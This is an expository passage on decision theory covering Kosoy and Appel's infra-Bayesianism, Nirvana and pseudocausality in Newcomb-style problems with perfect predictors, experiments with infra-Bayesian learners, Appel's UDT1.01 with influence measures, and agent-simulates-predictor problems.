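Kosoy and Appel therefore also need a continuity condition, even when Nirvana is infinite. A change to the agent's policy in the very distant future must make little difference to what can happen to the agent now. More exactly, they define the distance between two policies that first differ in round t as γᵗ. As this distance shrinks to zero, the difference between Murphy's options against the two policies must also shrink to zero.

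They illustrate the condition with a repeated Newcomb's problem. Suppose that in each round the predictor fills the box only if she expects the agent to one-box in the next 100 rounds. The condition allows this predictor, because changing what the agent would do in round 1,000,000 affects nothing before about round 999,900. It rules out a predictor who fills the box only if she expects the agent to one-box forever, because a single lapse, however late, would empty the box in the first round. A predictor may examine the agent's entire policy, as long as very late choices have very little effect on what she does now.

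Without the continuity condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose a predictor gives the agent $1,000 today if she expects it to pay $100 in some future year, and the agent discounts money by 5% a year. Paying after ten years costs it about $60 in today's terms, and paying after a hundred costs about 59 cents. The agent can always do better by planning to pay a year later, but if it never pays, it doesn't get the $1,000. Kosoy and Appel use this condition to prove that a best policy exists. For instance, if the predictor considered only the next hundred years, the best policy would be to pay in the last of them.

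The condition limits how much the distant future can matter, but it doesn't exclude unlikely situations. For example, a patron easily satisfies it if she asks what the tenant would do in a one-in-a-million flood this year. Her false forecasts would still be a problem with a finite Nirvana.

### Experiments with infra-Bayesian learners

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* reports experiments with an infra-Bayesian program that the researchers describe as the first working one for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The program can search just the extreme points of an infinite set of environments, because only those points can determine the worst case. In an initial test, the researchers gave the program a single hypothesis that left nothing unspecified, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian learner in four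 simple gambling games.

In the next experiment, the program chose repeatedly between two slot machine arms. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change every round, perhaps to the player's disadvantage. The program always chose the second arm, which guaranteed it an average payout of at least 0.4. The Bayesian learners it was compared with did worse in their worst case, but the researchers had made each of them certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. They acknowledge that a Bayesian who considered all allowed pairs equally likely would also have chosen the second arm.

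In a third experiment, one arm gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the learner had to find out which was which. In "risky" worlds, the learner could also lose 1,000 by choosing the better arm. The Bayesian learners started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian learner did not assign one. In the table, regret is how much less a learner could expect to win than someone who knew everything about its world. The Bayesian learners shown always chose the arm that looked best.

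| Share of worlds that were risky | Learner | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.60 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expected 99% | 4% | 9.60 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expected 1% | 65% | 609.60 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.60 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expected 1% | 1.5% | 0.40 |

The program did much better than a Bayesian who badly underestimated the danger, but no better than one who judged it correctly. It did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, so it was just as cautious when such worlds were rare as when they were common. When they were rare, this caution made it give up almost everything it could have gained from the better arm.

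None of these games involved predicting the learner. The researchers also ran the program in the simulations of Newcomb's problem described earlier. They averaged its results over 1,000 episodes at each level of the predictor's accuracy, and it consistently chose the best policy. They report that the same approach also found the best policy in versions of Death in Damascus and in a coordination game, some of which require random choices.

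These results are weaker evidence for infra-Bayesianism than they may seem. In Newcomb's problem, the program was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and nothing to be pessimistic about. Its model also took its policy directly as an input, so it could calculate what each policy would earn without using Nirvana. Any program that compared policies by their average winnings would have made the same choices.

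The experiments also didn't test a rare situation. The box in the simulations of Newcomb's problem was opaque, so the program always faced the choice the predictor had forecast. Testing whether a finite Nirvana leads an agent to undervalue a game with transparent boxes would require a program that can observe a box and then act. The researchers say their program doesn't yet plan over several steps, and that some of the work on extending it is under way.

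## Infra-Bayesian agents and perfect predictors

If Nirvana is infinitely good, an infra-Bayesian agent values the game with transparent boxes correctly unless the predictor's error rate is exactly zero. A perfect predictor never makes a false forecast, but the agent's hypothesis still lets Murphy choose one. If Murphy chooses the forecast that a one-boxer will two-box, the agent is certain to find the large box empty, so it can't contradict the forecast and never reaches Nirvana.

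The table shows the four policies when the large box can hold $100 and the small one holds $1. The agent's estimate for each policy is the lowest payoff Murphy can force.

| Policy | Actual winnings | Forecast Murphy chooses | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | $100 | Always two-box | $1 |
| Always one-box | $100 | Two-box if full, one-box if empty | $0 |
| Always two-box | $1 | Always two-box | $1 |
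| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | $0 | Two-box if full, one-box if empty | $0 |

An agent that follows the policy in the top row would actually win $100. But if Murphy has the predictor forecast that the agent always two-boxes, the agent finds the large box empty, takes both boxes as forecast, and gets $1. Always two-boxing also gets $1, so the two policies tie. If the agent breaks the tie by becoming a two-boxer, it actually wins only $1. If it becomes a one-boxer, it will win $100, but it would have accepted a sure $2 instead of playing.

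If Nirvana is infinitely good, the false forecast is worth an infinite amount to a one-boxer at any positive error rate, however small, but only $1 when the rate is zero.

Repeating the game doesn't help an infra-Bayesian agent if the predictor is perfect. Brittany Gelb works through a repeated version in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, with prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000 and a model that deletes contradictions instead of rewarding them. Suppose the predictor mistakenly fills the large box for 1% of two-boxers. In a single game, one-boxing at a full box is only as good as two-boxing, because a deletion is worth no more to the one-boxer than the $1,001,000 that a lucky two-boxer collects. But over 500 games, a one-boxer has a 99.3% chance of contradicting a false forecast, so one-boxing becomes the better policy. If the predictor is perfect, that chance is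 zero however many games the agent plays, and the agent comes to expect an empty box whatever it would do with a full one.

### Pseudocausality

Kosoy and Appel trace the failure to a condition that they call pseudocausality. Let Θ(π) be the set of probability distributions over histories that a hypothesis allows when the agent follows policy π, where a history is a complete sequence of observations and actions. The hypothesis is pseudocausal if, for every pair of policies π and π′,

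if μ ∈ Θ(π), and π′ could produce every history that has positive probability under μ, then μ ∈ Θ(π′).

In words, if two policies differ only in situations that have probability zero under some distribution, that distribution must be possible for both policies or for neither.

The game with a perfect predictor violates this condition. Let π be the policy of always two-boxing, and let π′ be the policy of one-boxing only if the large box is full. Θ(π) contains one distribution, in which the large box is certainly empty and the agent takes the $1. An agent following π′ would do the same at an empty box, so the condition requires Θ(π′) to contain this distribution too. But Θ(π′) contains only the distribution in which the box is certainly full and the agent gets $100. The policies differ only in what the agent would do with a full box, which a two-boxer never sees, but their payoffs differ by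 $99. Adding the missing distribution to Θ(π′) would satisfy the condition, but it would also let Murphy choose the $1 outcome again.

If the predictor errs 1% of the time, the violation disappears, because a two-boxer then finds a full box once in a hundred games and takes both, which an agent following π′ would never do. The condition therefore doesn't require the two policies to have the same outcome.

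Pseudocausality is stricter than the fairness condition that Yudkowsky and Soares set for decision problems. Their condition lets the outcome depend on anything the agent would do in the problem. Under pseudocausality, the outcome can depend on what the agent would do in a situation only if the agent has some chance of being in that situation. The transparent-box problem with a perfect predictor is fair but not pseudocausal.

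### Three repairs

In Kosoy and Appel's simplest repair, the agent explores and keeps track of what it intended to do. A coin flip in each game occasionally makes the agent do the opposite of what it intended. The predictor forecasts the agent's intentions and also foresees the coin flip, so when the flip will make the agent explore, she reverses her usual decision about filling the box. The agent goes to Nirvana if its intention on seeing the box differs from the one she forecast.

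Suppose Murphy makes the predictor forecast that a one-boxer intends to take both boxes. When the coin calls for exploration, the predictor expects the agent to reverse that intention and take only the large box, so she fills it. The agent sees the full box and intends to take only that one. The coin makes it take both, but its intention has already contradicted the forecast, so the agent goes to Nirvana. If the coin calls for exploration in 1% of games, the agent has a 1% chance of exposing the false forecast, just as if the predictor made mistakes at that rate.

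Exploration lowers a one-boxer's average winnings to $99, because even when the predictor forecasts it correctly, she leaves its box empty in 1% of games, and the coin then makes it take only the empty box. The repair also changes the problem, because the original predictor didn't have to foresee a coin. Kosoy and Appel suggest tracking intentions in Troll Bridge too. If exploration reverses the agent's intention 1% of the time, intending to cross is worth 9.9 and intending not to cross is worth −0.1, so the agent crosses.

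Alternatively, an acausal hypothesis assigns outcomes directly to policies and need not correspond to a set of environments. In this case, it assigns $100 to each policy that one-boxes at a full box, $1 to the policy that always two-boxes, and nothing to the remaining policy. Murphy has no false forecasts to choose from, so the agent one-boxes at a full box and doesn't need Nirvana. The hypothesis describes a perfect predictor accurately, but no set of ordinary environments, which respond only to the agent's actions, would give the same results.

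Kosoy and Appel can also keep the environments by allowing infinitesimal probabilities. They define a surmeasure, which is a probability distribution that also labels each history ending in Nirvana as possible or impossible. (Its probabilities need not add up to one.) A history with positive probability must be labelled possible. One with zero probability may be labelled possible too, in which case they write its probability as 0⁺, an infinitesimal quantity. A one-boxer whom the predictor takes for a two-boxer now has probability 0⁺ of finding a full box and reaching Nirvana. Kosoy and Appel treat even this chance of an infinite reward as infinitely good, so Murphy avoids the false forecast.

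They arrive at this idea by supposing that the agent knows only that the predictor's error rate is above zero and at most 1%. At every such rate, a false forecast is infinitely good for a one-boxer. But as the rate approaches zero, the environments approach one in which the box is certainly empty and the agent gets $1. If Murphy could choose that limit, he could use the false forecast again. Kosoy and Appel therefore redefine the distance between environments. If Nirvana can occur after t steps in one environment but not in another, the two are at least γᵗ apart, where γ is between 0 and 1. Shrinking the chance of Nirvana then never leads to an environment without it. They prove that adding all the missing limits under this distance produces exactly the surmeasures.

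This repair works only if Nirvana is infinitely good. An infinitesimal chance of a finite reward, however large, can't make up for losing $99.

### What the theorems prove

Kosoy and Appel call a hypothesis causal if it corresponds to a set of environments that respond only to the agent's actions, possibly by sending it to Nirvana. They prove that any pseudocausal hypothesis becomes causal when they add Nirvana wherever the agent departs from the policy that an environment assumes, and that removing Nirvana again gives back the original hypothesis. Removing Nirvana from any causal hypothesis leaves a pseudocausal one. They prove the same results for acausal hypotheses, using surmeasures.

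These translation theorems show that an agent makes the same choices whether we assign outcomes directly to policies or use environments with Nirvana. Which to use is partly a matter of taste, since some people may find Nirvana ugly and others may want to think of an agent as acting in an unknown environment.

Another theorem relates acausal hypotheses to UDT. Let S be a set of environments that may respond to the agent's whole policy, whether or not they forecast it accurately. Kosoy and Appel construct an acausal hypothesis Θ from S and prove that, for any utility function U, the same policies maximise

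min E(U | π, m) over the environments m in S

and

min E(U | μ) over the distributions μ in Θ(π).

The infra-Bayesian agent therefore does what UDT would recommend to someone who planned for the worst environment in S. If S contains only one environment, the agent follows UDT exactly. The theorem requires a version of the continuity condition in which the influence of very late choices fades at least as fast as some common rate across S. Any finite set of continuous environments meets this requirement.

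The theorem covers Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor because it uses acausal hypotheses. But it doesn't give a causal decision theorist a new reason to one-box, because the agent still chooses by comparing policies in advance.

### Which false forecasts an agent can expose

Kosoy and Appel think perfect predictors cause no trouble when an agent has to make a bad situation worse in order to prevent it, because a false forecast puts the agent in that situation, where it can show that the forecast was wrong. The trouble arises when the agent has to make a good situation worse in order to make it possible. A false forecast then keeps the agent out of the situation in which it could show the error.

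The table applies this test to earlier cases. It assumes that the predictor would be perfect apart from the false forecast that Murphy chooses.

| Case | Harmful false forecast | Chance of contradicting it |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem with an opaque box | A one-boxer will two-box | 1 |
| Deterrence | A firm defender won't retaliate | 1 |
| The Bomb case | A left-taker will take Right if Left holds a bomb | 1 |
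| The flood | A generous tenant won't give | 1 in 1,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging, million-to-one coin | A payer will refuse | 1 in 1 million |
| Transparent boxes | A one-boxer will two-box at a full box | 0 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | An honest man won't pay | 0 |

The table omits XOR blackmail because no false prediction hurts a homeowner who refuses to pay. If the predictor expected him to pay, he could also prove her wrong by ignoring her letter.

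In counterfactual mugging, the man's decision to pay doesn't affect whether the coin lands tails. Kosoy and Appel still classify the problem as pseudocausal, because tails has the same probability whatever Omega forecasts. If Omega wrongly expects him to refuse, he loses the $10,000 on heads but can still prove the forecast wrong by paying on tails. This holds even if tails comes up once in a million tosses. If tails were impossible and Omega still rewarded people for what they would have done, the problem would no longer be pseudocausal, because payers would get $10,000 and refusers nothing even though they differ only in a situation of probability zero.

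Transparent-box problems can fall on either side of the line, depending on what the predictor considers. Gelb describes a version in which the predictor leaves the large box empty only if it expects the agent to take both boxes on finding it empty. The best policy is then to take only the large box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. An agent that follows this policy wins $1,001,000 if the predictor forecasts it correctly. If the agent found the large box empty, it would leave the $1,000 behind and get nothing, but this would happen only if the predictor had wrongly expected it to take both boxes.

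Kosoy and Appel's formal condition is stricter than their informal test. In deterrence with a perfect attacker, the attacker never attacks a firm defender. A soft defender's policy is also consistent with not being attacked, so the condition requires that outcome to be possible for him too. The problem violates the condition because the attacker always attacks a soft defender. This violation is harmless, since Murphy gains nothing by making the attacker mistake a soft defender for a firm one.

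Gelb uses a weaker definition, which fits the informal test better. It requires only that the problem have some optimal policy π* such that any other policy leading only to histories π* could also produce is optimal too. Deterrence meets this definition because a soft defender's history contains an attack without retaliation, which a firm defender would never produce. The version of transparent boxes in which the predictor considers an empty box meets it for the same reason. The usual version doesn't meet it, because a two-boxer takes both boxes when the large one is empty, just as the best one-boxer would.

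### Destinies and contradictions

In 2021 Appel rebuilt the theory so that nobody has to add Nirvana by hand. In a pseudocausal hypothesis, Murphy now chooses among probability distributions over "destinies", which are complete histories of what the agent will observe and do. If the agent does something its destiny excludes, this creates a contradiction, and the agent gets the highest possible utility. The agent therefore affects the world by making bad destinies contradictory. In an acausal hypothesis, each destiny also comes with a policy, so the world can depend directly on the agent's policy.

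The reward for a contradiction comes from how the agent accounts for its own choice. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, and Murphy can choose between two distributions. The agent's act has probability 0.2 in one and 0.8 in the other, and leads to a utility of 0.5 in both. If the agent counted the possibilities its act excludes as 0, the act would be worth 0.1 or 0.4, and Murphy would choose the distribution that made the act unlikely. Appel counts them as 1, so the act is worth 0.9 or 0.6, and Murphy chooses the distribution that made it likely.

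This method gives the agent a reason to do whatever its hypothesis makes improbable. Appel illustrates this with an agent choosing between a left path worth 0.4 and a right path worth 0.5. Cosmic rays might corrupt its decision, in which case either path is worth 0. The agent is 99.9% sure that it will go left, and thinks it would go right only if cosmic rays had struck. An EDT agent goes left, because going right would be a sign of cosmic rays, so it never learns that the right path is better. The infra-Bayesian agent goes right, since it values left at 0.4006 and right at 0.999. It values right so highly because going right would almost certainly contradict its destiny.

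The agent has found the better path for a bad reason. By the same reasoning, it might launch nuclear weapons because it was sure that it wouldn't. Appel proposes leaving the agent's choice out of the probabilities. The hypothesis would contain a separate distribution for each choice, and Murphy could pick any of them. If cosmic rays reverse the agent's choice one time in a thousand, whichever path it chooses, left is worth 0.4006 and right is worth 0.5005, so the agent goes right.

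Appel also proves a limit on models in which the world has a hidden state that the agent influences only through its successive actions. Any such model that meets some technical conditions leads to a pseudocausal hypothesis, apart from a possible change of scale. Such a model therefore can't represent transparent boxes with a perfect predictor, because there the starting state has to depend on the agent's policy.

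Appel also returns to the problem that a finite Nirvana may not make up for a very small chance of exposing a false forecast. He imagines that the Egyptian god Anubis judges a dead agent by what it would do in some very unlikely situation in the afterlife. A misjudgment makes the agent much more likely to be devoured, and gives it only a tiny chance of Nirvana. The agent can stop worrying about misjudgments if they have little effect on its fate, or if it cares very little about its fate compared with Nirvana. Appel covers both possibilities with one condition:

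chance of contradicting the forecast ≥ x × change caused by the forecast.

The change is the distance from the distribution that results from the false forecast to the nearest one that a correct forecast allows. Appel measures this distance by the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Allowing false forecasts doesn't change the agent's estimate of any policy if the condition holds for every possible false forecast and the agent's ordinary utility lies between 0 and x, on a scale where Nirvana is worth 1.

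For transparent boxes with a small error rate e, the largest x that meets the condition is e/(1 − e). When e is 0.01, this is 1/99, so a Nirvana worth 99 times the largest ordinary prize is enough. When e is zero, x is also zero, and the condition doesn't guarantee that any finite Nirvana is enough.

### Can an agent learn the right hypothesis?

Kosoy and Appel admit that their solutions to these problems are "cheating, in a sense". They give the agent the right hypothesis at the start, so it knows what the predictor considers and how she responds. They also assume the agent knows its whole policy, including what it would do in situations it never reaches. Real agents don't know this. They think it would be more interesting to show that an agent could learn a problem by facing it repeatedly.

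Kosoy and Appel measure an agent's success under a hypothesis by its regret, the gap between the worst-case value of its policy and that of the best policy. A collection of hypotheses is learnable if some way of choosing policies brings the regret under each of them towards zero as the agent becomes more patient. They prove that an infra-Bayesian agent will learn any learnable collection if it initially gives every hypothesis in it a nonzero probability.

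Some collections aren't learnable. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes two environments in which the agent's first move sends it to Heaven or Hell forever. The move that leads to Heaven in one environment leads to Hell in the other, so no policy does well in both. Neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what an agent should do when there might be traps like this.

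Gelb proves that repetition solves the difficulty with false forecasts for problems that meet her definition of pseudocausality. As the agent becomes more patient, the lowest loss it can guarantee in the model approaches the lowest loss possible in the real problem. Policies that become optimal in the model also become optimal in the real problem.

Her proof works because any forecast that makes an optimal agent do worse than it should has some minimum chance, above zero, of leading to a contradiction. Suppose this chance is 1% per round. After 459 rounds with harmful forecasts, the model has deleted more than 99% of the original probability. Murphy can therefore hurt the agent in only a limited number of rounds, which matter less the more patient the agent is. With transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, the minimum chance is zero, so Murphy can make a harmful forecast in every round.

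An agent with the right model among its hypotheses must therefore learn to choose well in a pseudocausal problem to achieve low regret. Kosoy contrasts this with classical reinforcement learners, which can fail to reach the best reward in repeated problems like Newcomb's. But she describes infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning as a standard for an agent to meet, not a particular algorithm. Later work has made progress on algorithms. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (first author Appel), announced in *New paper infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory*, extends a very general classical theory of regret to infra-Bayesian agents, although its bounds are somewhat looser. The algorithm behind its upper bound forms beliefs by a method similar to logical induction and then acts on them.

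Kosoy is inclined to think that we shouldn't expect agents to succeed when the boxes are transparent and the predictor is perfect, though she calls this debatable. If a predictor wrongly expected a one-boxer to two-box, the agent's experience could never correct the error, but a perfect predictor doesn't make that mistake. An agent that sometimes changed its mind about what it would do with a full box could notice that the box was full only when it intended to one-box. To learn from this pattern, it would have to remember its intentions as well as its observations and actions, and a destiny doesn't include intentions.

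## Updateless choice with limited computation

Under updateless decision theory, an agent chooses its whole policy before it observes anything. No real agent has time to do this, but predictors may judge it by what it would do in any of a vast number of rare situations. Appel addresses this problem in *UDT1.01* (2024), a series of posts published under the name Diffractor. Appel planned ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but the series index lists only the first five.

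Suppose an agent chooses between two acts at each step and then makes one of two observations. Over ten steps, it might have to act after any of 1,023 observation histories, including the empty one at the start. It therefore has 2¹⁰²³ policies, or about 10³⁰⁸, which is too many to compare.

The agent could instead choose one act at a time. UDT originally worked this way, as *UDT1.01* explains. When the agent found itself in a situation, it picked the act with the highest expected utility ex ante. But the best act in one situation may depend on what the agent would do in another. Suppose Omega tosses a coin, tells a man the result and asks him to name a colour. She pays him $100 if he would say "red" however the coin landed, $10 if he would say "blue" however it landed, and nothing if his answers would differ. If he assumes he would say "blue" on tails, his best answer on heads is also "blue",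 and vice versa, so he gets $10 instead of $100. A later version, UDT1.1, avoids this by choosing the whole policy at once, but the agent must then choose among all 10³⁰⁸ policies again.

No shortcut works for every possible environment, because for any policy there could be a predictor that rewards that policy and punishes all others, however slightly they differ. Appel therefore looks for a restricted class of environments in which choosing one act at a time does reasonably well.

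### Plannable and unplanned observations

An agent can write down in advance what it will do if it sees a full box or hears that a coin has landed tails. Appel calls these observations plannable. An unplanned observation is any other information that affects what the agent does, including the results of its own calculations.

A government deciding what it would do if another country attacked has to estimate how much its readiness to retaliate reduces the chance of an attack. A different estimate would have led to a different plan. The estimate therefore affects the government's behaviour just as a report from the border would, but the plan doesn't include a way to respond to the estimate.

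The government could make a longer plan that covers every possible estimate. But to choose among such plans, it would have to estimate how well each would work, and it would have no plan for responding to those estimates. Putting everything into the prior doesn't help either, because the agent has to calculate what a rich prior implies, and the results are again observations it has no plan for.

Observations that an agent didn't plan for are also useful. If one of two roads is blocked, a traveller who learns which one before choosing always gets through, while one who chooses first gets through half the time. A traveller who foresees that he will learn this can also always get through with the plan "take whichever road is open", but one who can't foresee it needs to leave himself some freedom to decide later.

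Appel therefore asks for an agent that learns from unplanned observations but never does worse than if it had committed to an act based only on plannable ones. Such an agent has to learn from experience which commitments are beneficial, and then behave as if it had made them at the start.

### When effects add up

The assumption that Appel calls local affineness makes an environment much simpler to describe. It requires the effects of what the agent would do in different situations on its next observation to add up. With two acts and two observations, called 0 and 1, the chance of observing 1 after a history h must have the form

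c + m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + …,

where xᵢ is the probability that the agent would choose act 1 in situation i. The constants c and mᵢ may depend on h but not on the agent's policy.

The usual transparent-box problem meets this condition. If the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent would leave the $1,000 at a full box with probability x, the chance of a full box is 0.01 + 0.98x. The stricter version, in which the agent must also be willing to leave the $1,000 at an empty box, doesn't meet it. If the agent would do that with probability y, a natural formula for the chance of a full box is 0.01 + 0.98xy. The agent's behaviour at an empty box then affects this chance only if the agent would also leave the money at a full one.

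The table shows how many numbers it takes to describe an environment with two acts and two observations. Without the assumption, the description needs a separate probability for every combination of policy and history. With it, each history needs only one constant and one effect per situation.

| Steps | Situations | Numbers needed for any environment | Numbers needed if effects add up |
|---|---|---|---|
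| 3 | 7 | 896 | 56 |
| 5 | 31 | about 67 billion | 992 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10³¹¹ | about 1 million |

The general description grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps, while the shorter description grows only exponentially. The growth is doubly exponential because the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations.

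An agent can reduce the number of values it needs further by tracking how its acts affect its expected utility, without working out which events cause the effect. For instance, someone may find that keeping secrets generally serves him well without knowing which people trust him because of it. Over ten steps, this reduces the million numbers to roughly two thousand. Appel would like to reduce them further by grouping similar situations, but has no principled way to do so.

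If the effects aren't additive, the agent can still approximate the environment near the policy it expects to follow, as long as small changes in that policy have smooth effects. This is like replacing a curve with its tangent, and it is less accurate for bigger changes.

Even when the effects on probabilities add up exactly, the effects on expected utility may not. In Appel's Surprise Game, an agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared, and the chance that the monster is prepared equals the agent's probability p of fighting. The expected utility is

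0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²,

which is highest, at 0.5625, when p is 0.25. An agent that always fights gets nothing.

Appel suggests that the agent estimate its own probability of fighting and check whether fighting slightly more often would help. It fights if the estimate is below 0.25 and takes the safe option if it is above. An agent that learns to predict itself well should end up with an estimate close to 0.25 and fight about a quarter of the time, without a random device. The same method can improve a policy one situation at a time. It may stop at a policy that no small change would improve, such as always saying "blue" to Omega, but Appel expects it to do well in practice when there are many situations to adjust.

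### Influence measures

When effects are additive, the absolute value of mᵢ is how strongly the agent's act in situation i influences what it observes after h. Together, these absolute values make up the influence measure of h.

*UDT1.01* includes a two-branch version of counterfactual mugging with a fair coin. Omega asks the agent for $10 on tails, and the prize on heads is $100. Suppose Omega is right 95% of the time. If the agent would pay with probability x, its chance of the prize on heads is 0.05 + 0.9x. Its act on tails therefore has an influence of 0.9 on what follows heads, which is the difference s that its disposition makes to the forecast.

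He multiplies each effect by the probability of the branch where it occurs. Paying gains him 0.5 × 0.9 × $100 = $45 on heads and costs him 0.5 × $10 = $5 on tails, so its expected value before the coin flip is $40. With the million-to-one coin, the influence would still be 0.9.

Appel also offers a rule of thumb for when an agent should worry about its influence on the start of its history. If a situation is more probable than the influence its act there has on the start, the agent should mostly try to make that situation go well. If the influence is greater, the effect on the start will usually matter more. Suppose the patron hands the tenant his envelope on New Year's Day. The tenant's response to a flood has an influence of 0.9 on what he finds inside, and the flood has a probability of 0.001, so he should mainly consider how his response affects the envelope's contents. The rule is the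 condition sB > pk with the stakes B and k treated as equal.

### How many rare situations can matter

Without a further condition, an influence measure can be large for any number of situations. Appel derives a limit from what the posts call *strong* local affineness, which requires the formula to give a valid probability for every policy. One policy chooses act 1 wherever that raises the probability and act 0 wherever act 1 would lower it, and another does the reverse. The probabilities under these two policies differ by the sum of all the influences, and since both lie between 0 and 1, that sum can't exceed 1.

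At most ten situations can therefore have an influence of 0.1 or more on the same event. In the usual transparent-box problem, what the agent does when it sees a full box has an influence of 0.98 on whether the box is full, so its acts in all other situations can have a combined influence of at most 0.02.

Suppose the patron picks one of a thousand possible disasters at random and fills the envelope if she expects that, in that disaster, the tenant would give. If she is 95% accurate, each disaster has an influence of 0.0009, for a total of 0.9. Suppose instead that she never errs and fills the envelope only if he would give in every one of the thousand disasters. If his policy is to give in all of them, she would leave the envelope empty if he refused in any one, so each disaster has an influence of 1 and the total is 1,000. A tangent at that policy would put the probability of a full envelope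 at −1 if he refused in two disasters. Appel's weaker form of local affineness allows such impossible values as part of an approximation, so it does not limit the total influence.

The limit also applies to each event separately. If a thousand patrons each prepared an envelope and asked about a different disaster, each disaster could have an influence of 0.9 on one envelope, and the tenant would have a thousand rare situations to think about.

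Some situations have an influence on the start of the agent's history that is greater than their probability. The limit keeps these influences from adding up to more than 1, so the probabilities of these situations must add up to less than 1. The agent should therefore defer to its initial self no more than about once on average, but an unlucky agent could do so many times. For example, if a thousand situations each have a probability of one in a million and an influence of one in a thousand, the agent would defer in all of them, and it could meet one after another.

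Appel wants a guarantee for unlucky agents too, because a poor prior could otherwise tie an agent to foolish commitments forever. One condition could be that, along every history, the ratio of a situation's influence to its probability averages to zero in the long run. The agent would then defer to any given early self in a shrinking share of its decisions. Kosoy and Appel's continuity condition, by contrast, limits only the effect of very late choices.

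Strong local affineness rules out the patron who demands generosity in every disaster, but people can make such demands. An agent that assumes it will never meet such a patron can calculate more easily, but it will choose badly if it meets one.

### What the agent adds up

UDT1.01 combines four kinds of effect. Appel calls an effect on the agent's past "retrocausal" and an effect on a branch that the agent isn't in "acausal". Both happen because somebody responds to a forecast, so nothing travels back in time.

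| Effect | Example | Whose beliefs the agent uses |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The hitchhiker has $1,000 less after paying | Its present beliefs |
| Retrocausal | The driver picked him up because he would pay | Those of the past self affected by the decision |
| Acausal | Omega gives the prize on heads because the man would pay on tails | Those of the latest self that didn't know which branch it would be in |
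| Correction for foreseeable mistakes | A rival can see a promise made today but can't foresee a choice made tomorrow | Those of the earlier self that expects the mistake |

For the first three effects, the agent uses the beliefs it held at the last moment when it could still commit itself and had not yet seen the effect of the decision. A later self would usually know more, but the man who has seen tails would dismiss the prize on heads because the coin didn't land heads. A much earlier self would have preferred to wait and learn more before committing.

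The correction is needed because waiting can be harmful. An agent that expects to be wiser tomorrow should normally leave the decision until then. But if a rival responds only to commitments she can see now, deciding today has an advantage that the same decision tomorrow would lack. The later self may ignore this advantage, so the earlier self corrects for this mistake.

The agent can still break a commitment if the causal effects turn out much more important than it expected. Suppose the man in the two-branch example learns after tails that he needs his last $10 for a train ticket, and that catching the train is worth $200 to him. Paying now has a causal cost of 0.5 × $200 = $100, which is more than the $45 it gains on heads, so he keeps the money, whereas a fixed policy of paying on tails would have made him miss the train.

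Appel reports a proof that, under certain assumptions, adding a little UDT1.01 to an agent's current method works at least as well as adding a little of any other method. The result concerns small changes and doesn't show that the agent will reach the best policy. Appel also calls the assumptions concerningly strong and could not get the algorithm to work directly with logical induction, the method meant to supply its beliefs.

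### A predictor weaker than the agent

Most of the predictors discussed so far knew at least as much about the agent's choice as the agent did. Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem, known as "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent can simulate the predictor completely, while the predictor knows only the agent's decision theory and computing power.

The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether the opaque box is full. It then treats the contents as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can't run the agent's whole calculation, but she can follow this short argument, so she leaves the box empty. The agent gets $1,000, and its simulation correctly shows her predicting that it would take both boxes.

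*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes the problem precise with a model by Vladimir Slepnev, in which the predictor fills the opaque box if she can prove that the agent will one-box. The agent looks for a proof that some act would bring $1,001,000, then for a proof that some act would bring $1,000,000, and so on down. It performs the first act for which it finds such a proof.

Suppose the predictor uses the standard axioms of arithmetic and the agent uses the stronger axioms of set theory. The agent can prove that the predictor's axioms imply only true statements, and therefore that the box is full exactly when the agent one-boxes. It can then prove that one-boxing brings $1,000,000, and it finds no proof of a better outcome, so it one-boxes and the predictor fills the box.

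In the reverse case, the predictor has the stronger axioms, but the agent has enough time to reproduce her entire search. The agent can find out what she did, but can't prove from its weaker axioms that her proofs are reliable. If the box were full, the agent would prove that taking both brings $1,001,000, and if it were empty, that taking both brings $1,000. The agent takes both in either case. The predictor can quickly prove this, so she leaves the box empty. One reader suggests that two-boxing might be right for an agent that can't tell whether its predictor's axioms are consistent. He still finds it worrying that the agent can prove that one-boxing would bring nothing, but can't prove that it would bring $1,000,000.

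A stronger predictor can also lose to a weaker player who decides without simulating anything. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. Each is paid the number they wrote, but only if the two numbers add up to no more than 10. A human expects an updateless agent to foresee his choice, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. It would have done better by committing to 5 before working out what he would do, provided he could have foreseen that commitment. But if both players commit to 9, neither gets anything.

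### Choosing a policy early

The agent can keep its computing power and still win Newcomb's problem, as long as it settles its policy at a point in its reasoning that the predictor can follow. Demski works out such a method in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), using logical induction. An agent with time for n steps of thought stops first after a much smaller number of steps, f(n). It then chooses the program p that maximises

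E(U | policy = p),

calculated with the beliefs it has at that point. The program specifies how to use the beliefs that the agent will have after all n steps. Demski's example is f(n) = log n, which for a billion steps would mean choosing the program after about 30.

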